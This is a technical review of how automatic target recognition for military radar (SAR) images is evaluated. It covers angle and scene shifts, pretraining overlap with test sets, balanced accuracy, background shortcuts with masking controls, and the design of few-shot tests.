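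Moving half of the training chips to 60 degrees leaves accuracy at the 45-degree test angle at 71.3%. Shaya concludes that training on both sides of the test angle adds little. But training at 60 degrees alone gives only 49.8% on the same test, so the mixture might have been expected to score between 50% and 71%. It matches the better of the two training sets used alone, which suggests that views from either side complement each other.

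This result applies when the gap stays the same, but in practice the main reason to add an angle is to shrink it. Suppose a user expects all four angles equally often. The best single training angle, 45 degrees, averages about 63% across the four, including held-back chips at the training angle. Training at both 30 and 60 degrees raises the average to about 70% and accuracy at the worst angle from 41.6% to 54.9%. Spreading a fixed budget over more angles therefore makes sense for a user who doesn't know which angle the aircraft will fly.

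Shaya didn't test larger budgets, where each angle could have plenty of chips and extra angles might help even at the same gap. Liu and colleagues' depression test offers limited evidence on whether more chips at a single angle help. Their ConvNeXt could train on all the chips at 15 degrees, about 22,500 by Shaya's count, while Shaya's had 8,280. Liu's network scored 9 points higher at 30 degrees and 4 points higher at 45 degrees, but slightly lower at 60 degrees. The two networks were also trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that more data from a shallow angle helps at a very steep one.

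The experiment also used the same five scenes for training and testing, so accuracy would probably be lower than these figures if both the angle and the scene were new. Because the dataset has only 15-degree steps, it can't show how quickly accuracy falls within the first 15 degrees.

### Pretraining on the test conditions

Collecting labelled images at every angle and in every scene is expensive, so several groups have tried pretraining on unlabelled radar images instead. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) reports much higher scores under changed conditions than Liu and colleagues do. The strength of this evidence depends on which images were used for pretraining.

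Inkawhich, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, started from DINOv2, a public vision model pretrained on images from the web. He continued its training on radar images with the same self-supervised method, in which the network learns, without labels, to produce matching features for different crops and distortions of the same image. For the model called p1, he used about 110,000 radar images from nine public datasets of ships, land cover and simulated vehicles, none of them from ATRNet-STAR. For p3, he added the 68,091 training chips of SOC-40, without their labels.

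He then trained each model on the labelled chips of each test. The results below use LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for each class, so they are only roughly comparable with Liu and colleagues' figures.

| Test | DINOv2, no radar pretraining | p1 | p3 | Test chips in p3's pretraining |
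|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 23.0% | 27.1% | 47.6% | about 54,400 of 77,791 |
| New depression angles | 45.6% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 52,260 of 74,855 |
| New azimuths | 34.8% | 36.6% | 66.0% | about 55,100 of 78,739 |
| New polarization | 87.7% | 84.5% | 95.5% | about 51,100 of 73,014 |
| New band | 95.2% | 94.0% | 97.6% | about 19,400 of 27,763 |
| MSTAR, 13° change of depression | 84.8% | 95.7% | 96.5% | none |
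| SAMPLE, simulated to measured | 58.8% | 67.9% | 79.3% | none |

#### Working out the overlap

The last column follows from the official splits. SOC-40 and the scene test divide the same 97,375 chips differently. p3 was pretrained on the SOC-40 training set, which has 68,091 chips. The scene test's training set has only 19,584, so at least 48,507 of p3's pretraining chips must be in the scene test's test set, which is 62% of that test set. Because the SOC-40 training set is a random 70% sample of all the chips, the likely overlap is 70% of the test set, or about 54,400 chips.

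The same reasoning gives at least 63% for the azimuth test and 60% for the polarization test, and 70% is again the likely figure for both. Shaya lists the SOC-40 chips at each angle, so the depression test needs no estimate. The training part contains 17,379 chips at 30 degrees, 17,389 at 45 and 17,492 at 60, a total of 52,260 of the 74,855 chips at those angles.

Most of the remaining 30% of test chips have companion chips from the same look in the SOC-40 training set, so they aren't really new to p3 either. If SOC-40 assigned chips independently, the chance that all four chips of a look were left out of training is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, so the pretraining covered about 99% of looks in at least one polarization.

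#### What p3's gains show

Inkawhich acknowledges the overlap in an appendix and marks the affected scores. He argues that the test is still fair as transductive learning, in which a model adapts to the same images it will have to classify. In practice, an air force might collect unlabelled images of a region for months before it needs to name the vehicles in them. But p3's images were unusually convenient, because someone had already found the vehicles and cut out the chips, which showed the same 40 vehicles as the test.

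The gains of 20 to 29 points on new scenes, depression angles and azimuths therefore show that unlabelled images of the test conditions are very useful, but not that p3 would handle a scene or angle missing from its pretraining.

The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison, because neither model's pretraining included MSTAR or SAMPLE. On MSTAR, p3 gains only 0.8 points over p1, but p1's 95.7% leaves little room for improvement. With a simpler classifier, which gives each test chip the class of the most similar training chip, p1 gets 86.4% and p3 gets 90.7%. On SAMPLE, where the training chips are simulated and the test chips are measured, p3 gains 11.4 points. The extra vehicle chips therefore also help on other datasets, and some of p3's gain on ATRNet-STAR probably comes from this general benefit.

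One way to measure that part would be to pretrain a model only on the training side of each split, such as the 19,584 chips from sand and bare soil for the scene test. None of Inkawhich's four models was pretrained this way. Full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights, offers some indirect evidence. It lowers p3's accuracy from 66.0% to 43.7% on new azimuths and from 47.6% to 33.9% on new scenes. One would expect this if much of p3's advantage came from features fitted to those particular images, and the retraining overwrote them.

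Radar pretraining adds surprisingly little accuracy on ATRNet-STAR without exposure to the test conditions. After LoRA training, p1 is within 2 points of plain DINOv2 on new depression angles and azimuths, and 4 points ahead on new scenes. On new scenes, p1 reaches 27.1%, below the 33.6% of HDANet, a network designed to separate vehicles from their surroundings.

Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because results for essentially the same pretrained model on the same test have varied by 7 points. On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 19.5% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 16.8% in Shaya's, while Inkawhich got 14.6% with LoRA and 21.6% with full fine-tuning.

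### Scores for each class

Overall accuracy can be high even when a recognizer fails completely on some classes. This is less of a problem in ATRNet-STAR, where the vehicle classes have similar numbers of chips, than in ship datasets, where most of the ships are cargo ships.

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, used two datasets from different satellites, OpenSARShip (resolution about 20 metres) and FUSAR-Ship (about 1.5 metres). They left six pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on each network's features to recognize cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They then tested each classifier on the dataset it had not been trained on.

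A network called Prithvi, trained on OpenSARShip and tested on FUSAR-Ship, got 64.5% of the ships right. That looks like a moderate loss from its 73.1% on OpenSARShip. But it recognized 99.8% of the cargo ships, none of the tankers and 0.3% of the fishing vessels. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

$$\frac{99.8 + 0.0 + 0.3}{3} \approx 33.3\%,$$

which is what guessing among three classes would get. Cargo ships make up 1,693 of the 2,626 test ships, so a program that answered "cargo" every time would also score 64.5%.

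Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank two networks in opposite orders. In the other direction, from FUSAR-Ship to OpenSARShip, SAR-JEPA had the highest overall accuracy of the six networks, at 58.2%, but its balanced accuracy of 29.3% was worse than guessing. SSL4EO had the lowest overall accuracy, at 29.4%, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 39.7%. It recognized 86% of the tankers but only 10% of the cargo ships, which were far more numerous.

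Balanced scores also give a better idea of how much error the change of satellite causes. Prithvi's balanced accuracy was only 36.0% on OpenSARShip itself, because it already called nearly everything there a cargo ship, so its score could hardly fall further on new data. SARDet100K, the best network on familiar data, shows the loss better. When it was trained on OpenSARShip, its balanced accuracy fell from 53.2% on that dataset to 32.0% on FUSAR-Ship. When it was trained on FUSAR-Ship, its balanced accuracy fell from 73.4% on that dataset to 36.8% on OpenSARShip.

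Rare classes make balanced accuracy noisy. The smallest class in FUSAR-Ship has 148 ships and counts for a third of the score. If a network recognizes half of them, the 95% margin of error for that class is about 8 points either way, which moves the balanced accuracy by nearly 3 points. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which class the network does badly on. Reporting the accuracy on each class, together with the score for always guessing the most common class, would have exposed Prithvi's failure immediately.

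### Reports from military systems

Public reports on military systems also describe large losses but give few details of the tests. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that first received images of a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it was right only about 25% of the time on images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The 90% in the title is the program's own confidence, not its measured accuracy. Simpson gave no sample size, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the test can't show which caused the failure. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies possible targets in drone and satellite images and other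 data, identifies about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven identifies fewer than 30% correctly. The report, which uses Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, doesn't list the object types or define a correct identification. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The US Army has since tried target recognition for drones with an operational unit, but ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, from October 2026, gives no accuracy figure.

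## Checking whether the score comes from the target or its background

A recognizer can name a vehicle correctly from the background alone. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose training images always show a tank on gravel and a truck on a meadow. A network that learns that gravel means tank makes no errors in training, or in testing if the test images come from the same two places. But it will call a truck on gravel a tank. Researchers call a cue like the gravel a shortcut.

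A score on MSTAR may come partly from the background, because the training and test chips often show a given vehicle on the same ground. The ground is all grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect its echo. Knowing only whether a chip came from Alabama or Florida wouldn't help much, because a network that named one vehicle for each site would be right about 20% of the time if all ten classes were equally common. Differences between individual patches of ground can reveal much more about which vehicle a chip shows.

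One such difference is brightness. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed that in MSTAR's ready-made display images at 30 degrees, the ground around the BRDM-2 scout car is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1 howitzer. A network trained to tell these two and a third vehicle apart was 97.2% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% on new test images they made from the raw data with balanced contrast. A network also trained on balanced images reached 88.5%. Rebalancing changes the vehicle's own pixels too, so the background may not account for the whole drop.

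### Early evidence

In 2004 Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on MSTAR with results on radar images that the British company QinetiQ had recorded in 2001. The vehicles in QinetiQ's images were off-centre and lacked the sharp-edged shadows found in MSTAR. According to Shaya, this comparison and a 2005 paper by Schumacher and Schiller showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) gave a similar reason for building a new dataset, noting that some methods classified MSTAR well even with the targets hidden.

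Later studies measured how much neural networks rely on clutter. According to Shaya's review, Feng Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone in 2018, and it classified more than 40% of images correctly. In the same year Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels influenced a network that was 97.6% accurate, and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. In 2021 Belloni's group found that a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter from the test images, and to 27% when they removed the target.

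### The masking controls

Shaya's 2026 study applies a simple set of controls to both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR:

1. Centre a square on the vehicle in every chip. Use one size of square throughout, because a square fitted to each vehicle would reveal the vehicle's size.
2. Make four versions of each chip. "Full" is the whole chip. "Background only" sets the square to zero. "Target only" sets everything outside the square to zero. "Mask position only" contains no radar image, just a map of where the square is.
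3. Train a separate network on each version, and test it on chips masked in the same way.
4. Compare each accuracy with chance.

Using the same mask in training and test matters because a network that had never seen a black square might fail for that reason alone. The mask-position version checks whether the square's position helps to identify the class, which it could because ATRNet-STAR's vehicles are off-centre. Shaya adjusted each chip's contrast using only the visible pixels, since a bright masked vehicle would otherwise have changed the brightness of the remaining background.

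The table gives averages over three training runs. ConvNeXt-Small was pretrained on photographs and SARATR-X on radar images. The square is 80 pixels wide on ATRNet-STAR. On MSTAR it is 96 pixels wide for background only and 64 for target only.

| Test | Network | Full | Background only | Target only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
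| MSTAR, standard | SARATR-X | 99.1% | 79.2% | – | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, SOC-40 | ConvNeXt | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, SOC-40 | SARATR-X | 91.3% | 67.5% | – | – | 2.5% |
| Scene split, held-back chips from training scenes | ConvNeXt | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Scene split, new scenes | ConvNeXt | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Scene split, new scenes | SARATR-X | 16.8% | 6.0% | 26.1% | – | 2.5% |

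On MSTAR, the 96-pixel square leaves only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, yet the network still identifies the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. Accuracy is almost the same with a 64-pixel square (74.9%), so the cue isn't confined to the ground right beside the vehicle. Even a small network trained from scratch reached 39.9% accuracy from a frame 8 pixels wide.

The ATRNet-STAR result is more surprising, because all 40 vehicles appear in the same three main scenes. SOC-40's random split allows near-copies of test chips into the training set, which probably explains much of the result. Shaya trained on 28,800 chips, about 30% of the dataset. If those were a random sample, about 65% of the test chips would have at least one training chip showing the same patch of ground in another polarization. The network could then identify a vehicle by recognizing where it was parked.

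The background-only chips may also contain traces of the vehicle. If one pixel covers roughly the distance the radar resolves, 0.12 to 0.15 metres, the 80-pixel square reaches only 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, many shadows are longer than that, so their ends would remain visible and give a clue to the vehicle's height. This mainly affects the 15-degree chips, which are 23% of the test set.

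### Whether a full-chip network uses the background

Background-only accuracy shows that the background contains a usable cue, but not that a network trained on full chips uses it. Likewise, the target-only result shows only that the vehicle would be enough. A network trained on full chips could score about 90% on SOC-40 without using the background at all. Testing whether it uses the background requires changing the background in the chips given to the trained network.

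Peng and colleagues tested six networks trained on MSTAR by keeping each test vehicle and its shadow but replacing the clutter around them with clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR data. Accuracy had been 96% to 98% and fell by 48 to 73 percentage points, which shows that the networks depended on the familiar background.

The size of the drop depends on what replaces the clutter. Filling the area with zeros lowered scores by 56 to 86 points, which for every network was 8 to 19 points more than using other real clutter. Both replacements remove the original cue, so the extra loss probably occurs because the blank area is unlike anything in the training data. Belloni's drop from 98% to 33% may be exaggerated for the same reason. Shaya's networks were trained with the black areas, but zeros can still be confused with radar shadows, which are also dark.

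Even the real clutter may look unnatural where it meets the vehicle. In a milder test, Peng and colleagues kept each vehicle's original ground and only dimmed or brightened the clutter by 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4 in amplitude. Dimming it lowered accuracy by 24 to 63 points, and brightening it lowered accuracy by 35 to 73. The networks had evidently learned the ground's usual brightness relative to each vehicle.

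Li and colleagues estimated how much each part of the image contributes to a network's answer. They divided each chip into target ($T$), shadow ($S$) and clutter ($C$), and recorded the network's score for the correct class, $v$, with every combination of parts visible. The Shapley value of the clutter is the average increase in score from adding it, over all orders in which the three parts could be added:

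$$\phi_C=\tfrac13[v(C)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac16[v(TC)-v(T)]+\tfrac16[v(SC)-v(S)]+\tfrac13[v(TSC)-v(TS)].$$

Across eight networks trained on full MSTAR chips, clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it exceeded the target's share. It was highest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a smaller version of Shaya's network, which classified 98.2% of the test chips correctly. On MSTAR, networks therefore use the background that the masking controls show to be informative. The exact shares depend on what fills the hidden parts, and Li and colleagues chose faint noise because zeros would resemble shadow.

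They also varied the clutter's brightness at random so that it no longer differed consistently between classes. Clutter then contributed less, but the larger networks still made considerable use of its texture, so correcting the brightness alone would not remove the shortcut.

### What the change of scene adds

On ATRNet-STAR, the scene split gives the clearest evidence that full-chip networks use the background. Removing the background raises ConvNeXt's accuracy on the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%. If the full-chip network had ignored the background, removing it should have made little difference. Accuracy rises in all three test scenes, by about 8 points in the city and factory but only 4 in the woodland.

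Background-only accuracy falls from 75.6% in the training scenes to 6.9% in the new ones, barely above the 5.2% from mask position alone. What the network learned about the ground was therefore useful only in the training scenes. The drop also suggests that leftover shadows contribute little to the background-only scores, although Liu and colleagues note that shadows are harder to see in the more cluttered scenes.

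Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network on new scenes. The network may have learned to associate a kind of ground with a vehicle, or bright echoes from nearby buildings and trees may disrupt its predictions even if it learned no such association. The mask removes both effects, so it can't distinguish them. Pasting the new test vehicles onto ground from the training scenes would help, but Shaya didn't try this.

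Background reliance also explains only a small part of the loss. Between the training scenes and the new ones, full-chip accuracy falls by 74 points and target-only accuracy falls by 64. Some of the 64-point drop may come from background inside the 80-pixel target-only square, because the median vehicle's bounding box measures 45 by 45 pixels and fills only about a third of it. Occlusion and layover also alter the image of the vehicle itself, which masking the background cannot undo.

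### SARATR-X and the background

In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, got more information from the background than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 5.9 points more accurate on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on SOC-40, and it was ahead in every training run. The two networks were almost equally accurate on full chips, so comparing their ordinary accuracy scores would not have shown this difference.

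The measurement shows only that SARATR-X can learn more from the background when it has nothing else, which does not establish the heavier reliance on background that Shaya describes. The scene split gives slightly more direct evidence. Masking the background there raises SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a small difference.

Shaya's untested explanation is that SARATR-X learned too much about terrain. Its pretraining hides parts of radar images and trains the network to reconstruct them. Most of a radar image is ground, so the network must learn the texture of ground in detail to do this well. That texture helps the network separate classes within one collection but is useless in a new place.

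The comparison can't confirm this, because the networks differ in more than their pretraining. They have different architectures, and Shaya enlarged the chips from 128 to 224 pixels for SARATR-X but not for ConvNeXt. A fairer test would pretrain one copy of HiViT, SARATR-X's architecture, on photographs and another on radar images, then run the same controls on both. Li and colleagues provide weak evidence in favour of photographs. Starting from photo-pretrained weights reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's use of clutter and raised its MSTAR accuracy from 55% to 98%, but they compared photo pretraining with no pretraining, not with radar pretraining.

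### Reducing the reliance on background

#### Cutting out the vehicle

The obvious remedy is to show the network only the vehicle. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that accuracy on MSTAR fell as they left more of the background visible, and argue that background features cannot help recognition. Shaya's results contradict this for MSTAR's standard test, where a network can identify most vehicles from the background alone and accuracy is slightly higher on full chips than on target-only ones. The reason to remove the background is that it stops helping when the location changes.

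Removing the background works well if the outline of the vehicle is accurate. Peng and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR vehicles and shadows cut out with SARbake, a public set of outlines derived from 3D models of the vehicles. The network was 97.3% accurate, and changing the clutter had no effect because the cutouts contained none. But making such an outline requires knowing which vehicle is in the image, which is what the recognizer is supposed to determine. With outlines from an automatic method, accuracy was 95.2% on the original chips and fell by 40.9 points when the clutter changed, because the new clutter disrupted the outlining.

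Automatic outlines can lower accuracy even when the clutter isn't deliberately changed. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained networks on simulated SAMPLE chips and tested them on measured ones. An ordinary network scored 93.8% with full chips but 70.1% when an automatic procedure kept only the vehicle and its shadow. The procedure could delete the vehicle along with the clutter when it stood out only weakly from the ground. Their method instead suppresses clutter inside the network, so a mistake in the outline doesn't erase part of the image before it reaches the network.

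#### Swapping the background

Another approach is to show each training vehicle on many different backgrounds, so that the ground no longer predicts the class. Geng and colleagues selected 175 pieces of MSTAR clutter, including grass, roads, trees and small buildings, and divided them into separate pools for training and test. Networks trained on the original chips scored 50% to 60% when the test vehicles were placed on new clutter. Swapping the training backgrounds as well raised the scores to more than 90%. With two altered copies of each training chip, the networks did about as well as they had on the unaltered test.

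Peng and colleagues went further and trained the network to produce the same features whatever the background. For each chip $x$ they made a copy $\tilde x$ with the clutter replaced by random noise or, less often, by zeros. Training then minimized

$$L=\tfrac12\left[E(x)+E(\tilde x)\right]+D\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $E$ is the usual classification error, $f$ gives the network's features and $D$ is the distance between the two sets of features. The distance gives extra weight to the features that change most when the clutter changes.

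After this training, real replacement clutter lowered the six networks' accuracy by less than 5 points, compared with 48 to 73 before. Accuracy on the original chips fell by at most 1.3 points. The method requires outlines of the vehicles during training but not in use. But the three networks originally designed for photographs still lost 18 to 22 points when the clutter became 3 decibels brighter.

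Research on photographs helps explain why background swapping suits MSTAR. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. In one experiment, every waterbird in training was on water and every landbird was on land. An ordinary network then had only 33.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Group DRO, a method that gives extra weight to the combinations a network does worst on, got 27.6%, since it had no waterbirds on land to learn from. Background swapping reached about 92% because it created the missing combinations. A small network trained on 287 roughly labelled images was enough to find the birds. MSTAR has a similar gap, because few vehicles ever appear on another vehicle's ground.

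Radar images are harder to recombine realistically than photographs. Pasting a tank's echo next to a tree doesn't recreate occlusion or layover. Swapping backgrounds can therefore teach a network to ignore the ground, but not to recognize a vehicle when its surroundings partly hide it or alter its echo.

These radar results also all come from MSTAR vehicles, with test backgrounds that the researchers inserted. ATRNet-STAR's scene split would be a harder test because its new backgrounds are real. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) trained a network on that dataset to separate vehicles from clutter without being given vehicle outlines. On new scenes, its separation scored 31% for agreement with the true outlines, where random division scores 0% and perfect separation 100%. The paper doesn't report whether the separation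 improved recognition. Shaya suggests swapping backgrounds, gradually dimming the background and penalizing attention to pixels outside the vehicle's box, but has not yet tried any of these on the scene split.

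## Setting up and scoring a few-shot test

The usual procedure for a few-shot test has five steps:

1. Choose the N classes and the number of examples K, and decide what the model may learn from beforehand.
2. Draw K labelled images of each class at random from a training pool. These N × K images are the support set.
3. Adapt the model to the support set, using training settings fixed in advance.
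4. Score the adapted model on separate test images of the same classes.
5. Go back to the unadapted model and repeat from step 2 with a new support set. Report the average accuracy and how much it varied.

The settings in step 3 need to be fixed in advance because a support set has no images to spare for validation. With one example per class, holding one back leaves that class with nothing to train on, so the tester has to choose the settings on other classes or another dataset. Tuning them on the test images would bring hundreds of labelled images into a test meant to allow five.

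K is the number of original images per class, excluding the altered copies that most methods make from them. *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* (2023) states this explicitly, and its 10-way 5-shot test starts from 50 radar images, however many copies the training then uses. The amount of copying can also depend on K. *Global in Local* (2023) used five of its 12 alterations when it had one or two examples per class, and three when it had more.

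The standard test gives every class the same number of examples. It therefore does not represent the case where a user adds an eleventh vehicle to an existing recognizer and has hundreds of images of the first ten vehicles but only five of the new one.

### Two tests with the same name

Researchers use "few-shot" for two tests that give the model very different help.

In one setup, the model pretrains on unlabelled images, and the support set supplies its only labels. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, collected about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips from public datasets. About 90% showed ship-like objects and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. He pretrained a network on them with SimCLR, which trains the network to give two altered copies of the same chip similar features and different chips different features. He then kept the network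 fixed and trained a small two-layer classifier on the support set.

The other test is meta-learning, in which the model trains on labelled images of other classes. The training consists of many small practice tests called episodes. Each episode picks N of the training classes, takes K examples of each as a support set, and adjusts the network so that it classifies further images of those classes correctly. One common design, the prototypical network, represents each class $k$ by the average of its support features,

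$$c_k=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_{k,i}),$$

and assigns a test image $x$ to the class whose average is closest to $f(x)$. After training, the tester runs the same kind of episode on new classes.

Inkawhich left meta-learning out of his main comparison because it requires a labelled dataset for pretraining, and he assumed that none was available. A meta-learning score may also depend on how closely the training classes resemble the new ones. DKTS-N, a meta-learning method from 2021, trained on labelled simulated vehicles from SARSIM, a dataset made to match MSTAR's imaging conditions. It also rotated every vehicle to the same heading, including those in the test images, apparently using the azimuths recorded in the MSTAR files. A recognizer in the field would have to estimate the azimuth, and errors in that estimate can lower DKTS-N's accuracy considerably.

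MSTAR is too small for meta-learning without outside data. *Azimuth-Aware Discriminative Representation Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) points out that several earlier methods split up the MSTAR data, so their results don't cover the whole dataset. If five of MSTAR's ten vehicles are used for training and five for testing, only one 5-way test task is possible. Splitting the 40 vehicles of ATRNet-STAR in half would allow 15,504 5-way test tasks. This is why Liu and colleagues recommend ATRNet-STAR, their dataset, for meta-learning.

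They also combined the two approaches by training networks on the labelled SOC-40 data without episodes, then fine-tuning them on five examples per class from other radar datasets. These networks were clearly more accurate on vehicles and aircraft than networks pretrained on photographs, but hardly more accurate on ships.

### The number of classes

With one example per class, Inkawhich's SimCLR model averaged 65.4% accuracy when choosing between two MSTAR vehicles, where guessing would get 50%, and 28.8% when choosing among all ten, where guessing would get 10%. The model's scores come from a version of the classifier that he also trained to reject unfamiliar objects.

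It is hard to say which of the two results is better. The 10-way score is 2.9 times chance and the 2-way score only 1.3 times. But the 2-way score covers 31% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy,

$$\frac{65.4-50}{100-50}\approx 0.31,$$

while the 10-way score covers 21%. No simple correction for chance makes tests with different numbers of classes comparable, so a comparison between methods should keep N the same.

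The choice of classes also affects how hard the test is. A 2-way test may pair a tank with a bulldozer, which is probably easy, or the BTR-60 with the closely related BTR-70. A 10-way MSTAR test always includes the difficult pairs.

### Which azimuths are in the support set

When each class has only one or two examples, the result depends largely on the azimuths of those examples. According to *Azimuth-Aware Discriminative Representation Learning*, radar images of a vehicle look dissimilar once the azimuth changes by more than about 50 degrees, while different vehicles seen from the same azimuth can look very similar. If the support set shows a T-72 from the front and a T-62 from the side, a test image of a T-72 from the side may look more like the T-62 example.

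A simple calculation shows how much luck is involved. If 50 degrees is the limit of usefulness, each example covers 100 of the 360 degrees around the vehicle. With K examples at random azimuths, the chance that a test view lies within reach of at least one of them is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{100}{360}\right)^K.$$

This gives 28% for one example, 48% for two, 80% for five and 96% for ten. Five evenly spaced examples would cover every view. The 50-degree limit is only a rule of thumb, and symmetry may help with views from the opposite side. Still, the calculation helps explain why accuracy rises so steeply over the first few examples.

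Drawing examples at random from the full circle also makes the test easier than many real situations. If an aircraft takes all five images in a single pass while its view of the vehicle changes by 10 degrees, the images together cover 110 degrees, or 31% of the circle, which is barely more than a single image covers. A test for that use should draw each vehicle's examples from one narrow range of azimuths.

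*Azimuth-Aware Discriminative Representation Learning* addresses the problem during pretraining. It compares images' features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for images of the same vehicle from very different azimuths, and towards 0 for images of different vehicles from the same azimuth. This requires many images with known classes and azimuths, and these images came from simulated vehicles.

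### What the model learned from beforehand

The content of the pretraining data can change a few-shot score more than anything else in the set-up. The table shows results for all ten MSTAR vehicles, with support images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test images at 15. The results for A-ConvNet, SimCLR and BYOL are Inkawhich's. BYOL is another self-supervised method, and he pretrained it on the same images as SimCLR. BIDFC is a 2022 method that pretrained on unlabelled MSTAR images. Its scores and those of DKTS-N come from the comparison in *SARATR-X* (2024), the paper that introduced the foundation model of that name.

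| Method | Learned beforehand from | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | nothing | 20.9% | 47.4% |
| SimCLR | unlabelled radar images, mostly of ships | 28.3% | 59.2% |
| BYOL | the same images | 32.8% | 65.1% |
| Azimuth-aware method | labelled simulated vehicles, unlabelled MSTAR images | 47.7% | – |
| DKTS-N | labelled simulated vehicles | 49.3% | 72.3% |
| BIDFC | unlabelled MSTAR images | 80.7% | 90.3% |
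| SARATR-X | photographs, unlabelled radar images including MSTAR | 85.2% | 95.9% |

Both methods that scored above 80% with one example had pretrained on unlabelled images of the test vehicles. Those images probably explain much of their lead, since a network can learn from them how a vehicle's appearance changes with azimuth, and a single label may then be enough to identify all the images of that vehicle. Access to such images doesn't guarantee a high score, though, as the azimuth-aware method also used unlabelled MSTAR images and reached only 47.7%. It gave them provisional labels taken from the simulated vehicles, which may have been a poor fit.

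A tester also has to check where the pretraining images came from. *SARATR-X* removed the test sets from its pretraining data before running these tests. But two of the other 13 datasets it combined, SAMPLE and SIVED, also contain MSTAR images, and the paper doesn't mention checking them for copies of the test chips. Some test images may therefore have remained in the pretraining data, though without their labels.

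SimCLR's result is more impressive than its rank suggests, because the network was pretrained mostly on ships and on no MSTAR vehicles, yet with five examples it scored 12 points higher than A-ConvNet. The background probably contributed little to this gain, because Inkawhich cropped the chips to 64 by 64 pixels. Shaya used the same square for the target-only control on MSTAR, and it excludes all the surrounding clutter that was enough to identify the vehicle in about three quarters of cases.

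*SARATR-X* compares pretraining data more cleanly, because it uses one architecture (HiViT) and changes only the pretraining images. The test has 25 classes: the ten MSTAR vehicles, five types of aircraft, and ten kinds of ship, sea and coastal image. The pretrained network stays fixed, and only a small classifier trains on the examples.

| Pretraining of HiViT, without labels | 5 examples | 20 examples |
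|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Radar images | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| Photographs, then radar images | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a method adapted to radar noise | 76.5% | 85.1% |

Pretraining on radar images scores about 12 points higher than pretraining on photographs, and combining the two scores higher still. The adaptation to radar noise, in which the network reconstructs the edges of objects instead of the raw pixels, adds 5 points with five examples but only 1 point with 20, so good pretraining matters most when labels are scarce. Some of the advantage of radar images may again come from MSTAR, which is in the radar pretraining set and supplies ten of the 25 classes.

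#### Unlabelled images of the test conditions

The rules of a few-shot test should state which unlabelled images the model may use. The strictest rule allows none from the test dataset. A looser one allows the unlabelled part of the training pool, which makes the test semi-supervised. The loosest allows the test images themselves.

The looser rules suit a user who has already collected images of the region, and the strictest rules suit a user who must deploy a recognizer somewhere new. Scores from different rules don't belong in one ranking, though researchers do compare them, as in the table of MSTAR results.

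### How much the score varies between draws

Inkawhich's 2023 accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but his statistics are still useful because he repeated each test 250 times. He gives the 2-way 1-shot accuracy as 65.4%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.5 points. That interval describes the average over many support sets. To find out how much a single run varies, one can work backwards. For $R$ runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the half-width of the interval is

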